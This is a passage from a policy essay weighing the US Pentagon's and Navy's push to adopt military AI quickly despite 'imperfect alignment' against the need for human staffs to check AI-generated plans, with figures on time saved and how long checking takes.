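The Pentagon's current strategy favours speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to accelerate what it calls America's military AI dominance. In a strategy announced in July, the Navy adopts the department's judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system may not fully do what its users intend. The Navy also plans an "AI War Council", which would approve in advance some wartime changes to the rules on data sharing and deployment.

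The best argument for this policy is that delay also gets people killed. A brigade that spends a day planning gives the enemy a day to mine the bridge, and it is easier to shell if it stays in place to plan. Human staffs make serious mistakes without AI, as the DASH-3 crews did when they forgot what was in their briefing. Most of the safeguards are also unproven, so an army could give up speed for protection that doesn't work.

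Armed forces also learn by using their tools. CSIS reports that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". If an army waits for perfect software, its officers may enter a war without ever having seen this kind of software fail. Rules can also go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new inventions can overtake an AI policy within six months.

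These are strong reasons to put planning tools into exercises now, but weaker reasons to skip checks on a real plan. CSIS recommends experimenting in American training areas and building careful evaluation around the AI, so fast learning and close checking can go together. But the Navy's main measure of progress could discourage checking. It is the time from capturing new data to producing a military effect, so a false report that led to a quick attack on the wrong place would score well.

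How long a staff can spend checking a tool's output depends on how much time the tool saves. A Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If officers spent 24 hours checking the result, they would still save about 85% of the original time. In DASH-2, the tools saved people about 16 minutes, and a careful review could take nearly that long.
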